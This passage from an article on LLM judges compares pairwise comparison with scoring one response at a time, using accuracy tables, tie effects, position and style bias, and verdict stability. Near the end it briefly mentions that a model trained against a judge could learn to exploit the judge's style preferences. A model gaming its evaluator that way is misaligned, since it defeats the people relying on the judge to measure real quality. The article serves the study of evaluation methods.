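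The MT-Bench test measures changes from the judge's own earlier verdict, not agreement with people, so the 35% also isn't an error rate. People may prefer confident or polite responses too, and if they do, some of the flips would have brought the judge closer to agreeing with them. A neutral rewrite would show how many flips come from rewording alone.

### A test with human labels and reference answers

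Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, tested both formats on five sets of human-labeled pairs. One set, LLMBar-Adversarial, is directly relevant to the worry about style because the response that people rejected has an attractive feature, such as an engaging tone or better formatting, but doesn't follow the instruction. The table shows the average accuracy of 11 open judges. The reference answers came from GPT-4o.

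| Data | Scores, no reference | Comparisons, no reference | Scores, with reference | Comparisons, with reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar-Natural | 77.8% | 83.1% | 82.7% | 86.8% |
| LLMBar-Adversarial | 65.0% | 61.7% | 71.7% | 74.9% |
| MT-Bench | 68.4% | 74.6% | 73.1% | 76.7% |
| InstruSum (summaries) | 60.8% | 70.2% | 67.4% | 74.5% |
| HREF (mixed tasks) | 67.2% | 72.0% | 73.1% | 82.7% |
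| Average | 67.8% | 72.3% | 73.6% | 79.1% |

Pairwise comparison does better on average and on every set except the adversarial one without references. That exception supports Tripathi and colleagues' conclusion with human labels, but the difference is only 3.3 points, far smaller than the gap between 35% and 9%.

Better prompts can also reduce the weakness. PrePair has the judge list each response's faults separately before comparing the responses, which raised accuracy on the adversarial set from 61.7% to 71.5%. Pairwise comparison reached 74.9% when the judge had a reference answer, higher than scoring one response at a time with a reference answer.

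Stronger judges show a similar pattern. Without references, GPT-4o's comparisons were right on 84.5% of the adversarial pairs, and the scores of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were right on an average of 84.0%. On the other four sets, the comparisons were more accurate by 5 to 11 percentage points.

Ties may again explain part of pairwise comparison's lead. Shi and colleagues scored responses from 1 to 5 and chose the higher-scoring one as the winner, but that rule doesn't settle what happened when scores were equal. If ties counted as errors, a 9% tie rate would be enough to produce the average 4.5-point gap found without references, because half credit for those ties would raise the result for single-response scoring by 4.5 points. In Wang, Zhang and Choi's test, whole-number scores tied far more often than that, even on a 9-point scale.

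Adding a reference answer mattered at least as much as the choice between scoring and pairwise comparison. It raised the accuracy of scores by 5.8 points, which put them slightly ahead of comparisons made without a reference answer.

### Whether people compare better than they rate

A separate argument starts from people. They often find it easier to say which of two things is better than to put a number on either, so comparisons may capture their opinions more reliably. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed a model of such choices in 1927. Each look at an item gives an impression that varies around its true quality, and the person picks the item with the better impression:

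$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{q_A-q_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, each q is the true quality of one item, and each σ is the standard deviation of the impressions of that item. If two answers differ by 0.5 points and both standard deviations are 0.5, the person prefers the better answer 76% of the time. If the person instead rates the answers on different days, and their standard for a 4 drifts enough to double the variance of each impression, the better answer gets the higher rating only 69% of the time, even before rounding.

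Ratings and comparisons can also contradict each other. According to Tripathi and colleagues, Bansal and colleagues (2024) found that ratings and rankings sometimes implied different preferences, for both human and AI annotators.

Ratings can be reliable, though. In *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), two people scored 450 responses to programming tasks, using a description of each score and a reference answer. Their scores had Pearson correlations of 0.74 to 0.86, depending on the task. By the conversion formula, that is equivalent to agreement on 76% to 83% of pairs, about the same as the 81% for people who compared MT-Bench responses, excluding ties. The tasks are very different, and the programming correlations pool responses to different instructions, so this only shows that careful ratings can be roughly as consistent as ordinary comparisons.

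Reliable human labels don't imply that the judge should use the same format people used. Less noise in those labels raises the highest agreement a judge can reach, whether it scores responses or compares them. The reasons people's scores drift also may not apply to a model. A person who has just read ten poor answers may be generous to the next one, but a judge that scores each answer in a new conversation doesn't see the previous ones.

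### Labels that favor one format

Most benchmarks for judges record which of two responses people preferred. This may favor pairwise comparison, because the judge then does the same task as the people and can be swayed by the same contrasts. For example, if people reading two answers together tend to prefer the one that sounds more confident, a judge with the same bias will agree with them more often.

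Human ratings provide a test. Liu and colleagues' results show that comparison can lead even then. So do those of *Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications* (2026), which used two much newer judges. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash judged about 4,900 records, each with a screenshot and a personal profile, either by scoring them from 1 to 7 or by comparing them. The table shows how often each method put two records in the same order as the human ratings on three dimensions:

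| Judge and format | First dimension | Second dimension | Third dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, scores | 68.3% | 70.6% | 75.5% |
| GPT-5.4, comparisons | 70.1% | 74.6% | 77.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, scores | 68.5% | 69.6% | 76.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, comparisons | 70.6% | 73.8% | 76.5% |

Pairwise comparison agreed with people better than scoring one response at a time, by 2 points on average and at most 4. The difference was about the same for pairs only one rating point apart, where comparing the responses directly should have helped most.

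The software-engineering study by Wang, Guo and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion and recommends scoring. The researchers derived their comparison labels from scores by averaging the two people's scores for each response and calling a pair a tie if the averages differed by less than half a point. About a third of the pairs were ties. For translations of code between programming languages, GPT-4o matched 57% of these labels, and the best method matched 65%.

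Those figures are better than they look, because guessing among three labels would be right 33% of the time. GPT-4o's scores for the same translations correlated with people's at 0.79. Under the normal model, if scores with that correlation were subtracted to label each pair, and the closest third of pairs were called ties, about 64% of the labels would match people's. So scoring probably did at least as well as comparison, but not dramatically better. The 64% may be too high, since the correlation pools responses to different instructions.

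Wang, Guo and colleagues also object that the most accurate judges rarely gave the same verdict when the responses changed places. This can't be right as reported. If a judge's two verdicts on a pair conflict, at most one is correct, so

$$\text{accuracy} \le \frac{1 + \text{agreement between orders}}{2}$$

One method supposedly agreed with itself on only 17% of translation pairs when the order of the two translations was swapped. That would limit its accuracy to 59%, but its reported accuracy is 65%. The 17% may instead count the pairs that got the same label both times, such as "first". Since a consistent judge would change its label after the swap, a low figure would then be a sign of consistency and would not count against the method.

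### When scores and comparisons contradict each other

The same judge often gives different answers in the two formats. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) found contradictions in 23% of pairs for Llama 3.1 70B, 28% for GPT-4o and 37% for Llama 3.2 3B. They count a pair as contradictory if the judge favors different responses in the two formats or gives a tie in only one.

Many of these contradictions come from coarse scores. Switching to a 100-point scale and averaging over the score probabilities lowered the rates to 15%, 23% and 29%. The remaining contradictions show that the judge applies somewhat different standards in the two formats, or that one format is noisier, but not which format agrees better with people.

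Comparisons can also contradict one another. A judge may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, a cycle that can't occur with separate scores. Tripathi and colleagues found inconsistent sets of three in 10.8% of cases for Llama 3 8B and 7.6% for Llama 3 70B. A few cycles do little harm to a ranking based on many comparisons, but when there are only three answers to choose from, a cycle leaves no clear winner.

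In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) examined how stable the verdicts are. Two small OpenAI models judged each of 29 pairs of good responses, chosen to be close in quality, 50 times in each format. On average, 13.6% of a judge's comparisons differed from its usual verdict on the pair. For the median pair, the rate was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but for each judge it exceeded 20% on 8 of the 29 pairs. A majority vote needed 11 runs on average to match the 50-run verdict 95% of the time.

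The two responses' average scores differed by only 0.19 points out of 10 for one judge and 0.36 for the other. Yagubyan argues that comparison therefore exaggerates weak or nonexistent differences. That is possible, but the scores averaged 9.3 and 9.4, which left little room for a difference to show. The statistical test doesn't settle this either, because it only checks whether one model's responses scored higher over all the questions, and real differences in opposite directions would cancel out. Without human labels, a judge's consistent preference between two answers that both score 9 could reflect a small real difference in quality or a bias.

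Testing which format agrees better with people on a particular task requires human labels only for the pairs on which the two formats pick different winners. Pairs on which they give the same verdict can't affect the difference in accuracy. If one format is right on at least 61 of 100 pairs on which they disagree, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Pairs with tied scores need a separate check of whether pairwise comparison picks the response people prefer in clearly more than half of them.

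### Which judges and tasks the claim fits

Pairwise comparison most clearly agrees better with people when a capable general model chooses between two answers to the same prompt and the better answer has a real but modest advantage. In the studies that use human labels and deal with ties, agreement is roughly 2 to 4 percentage points higher with comparison than with single-response scoring. Much larger gaps usually involve whole-number scores with many ties, as in Landesberg's test, which also used another AI's scores as the reference. Comparison also works well for ranking summaries or stories on a single quality, provided people see differences between them.

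The evidence for small judges is mixed. Pairwise comparison helped 7-billion-parameter models rank news summaries, but averaged scores were more accurate on RewardBench. Since the studies use different prompts and numbers of judgments, it makes sense to test both formats when using a small judge.

Scoring responses one at a time is safer than comparing them when a response can win by style alone, particularly if a model is being trained against the judge and could learn to exploit its preferences. If comparison is necessary in these cases, the judge should have a reference answer or assess each response separately first. Scoring is also better when most responses are equally good, because a tie is then often the correct result.

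The two formats also work well together. A user with ten answers to a prompt can give each one an average score, weighted by the judge's probability for each possible score, and then compare only the top two or three, showing each pair in both orders. This uses comparison where scores are least able to separate the answers, and the scores still show whether the winner is good enough to use.
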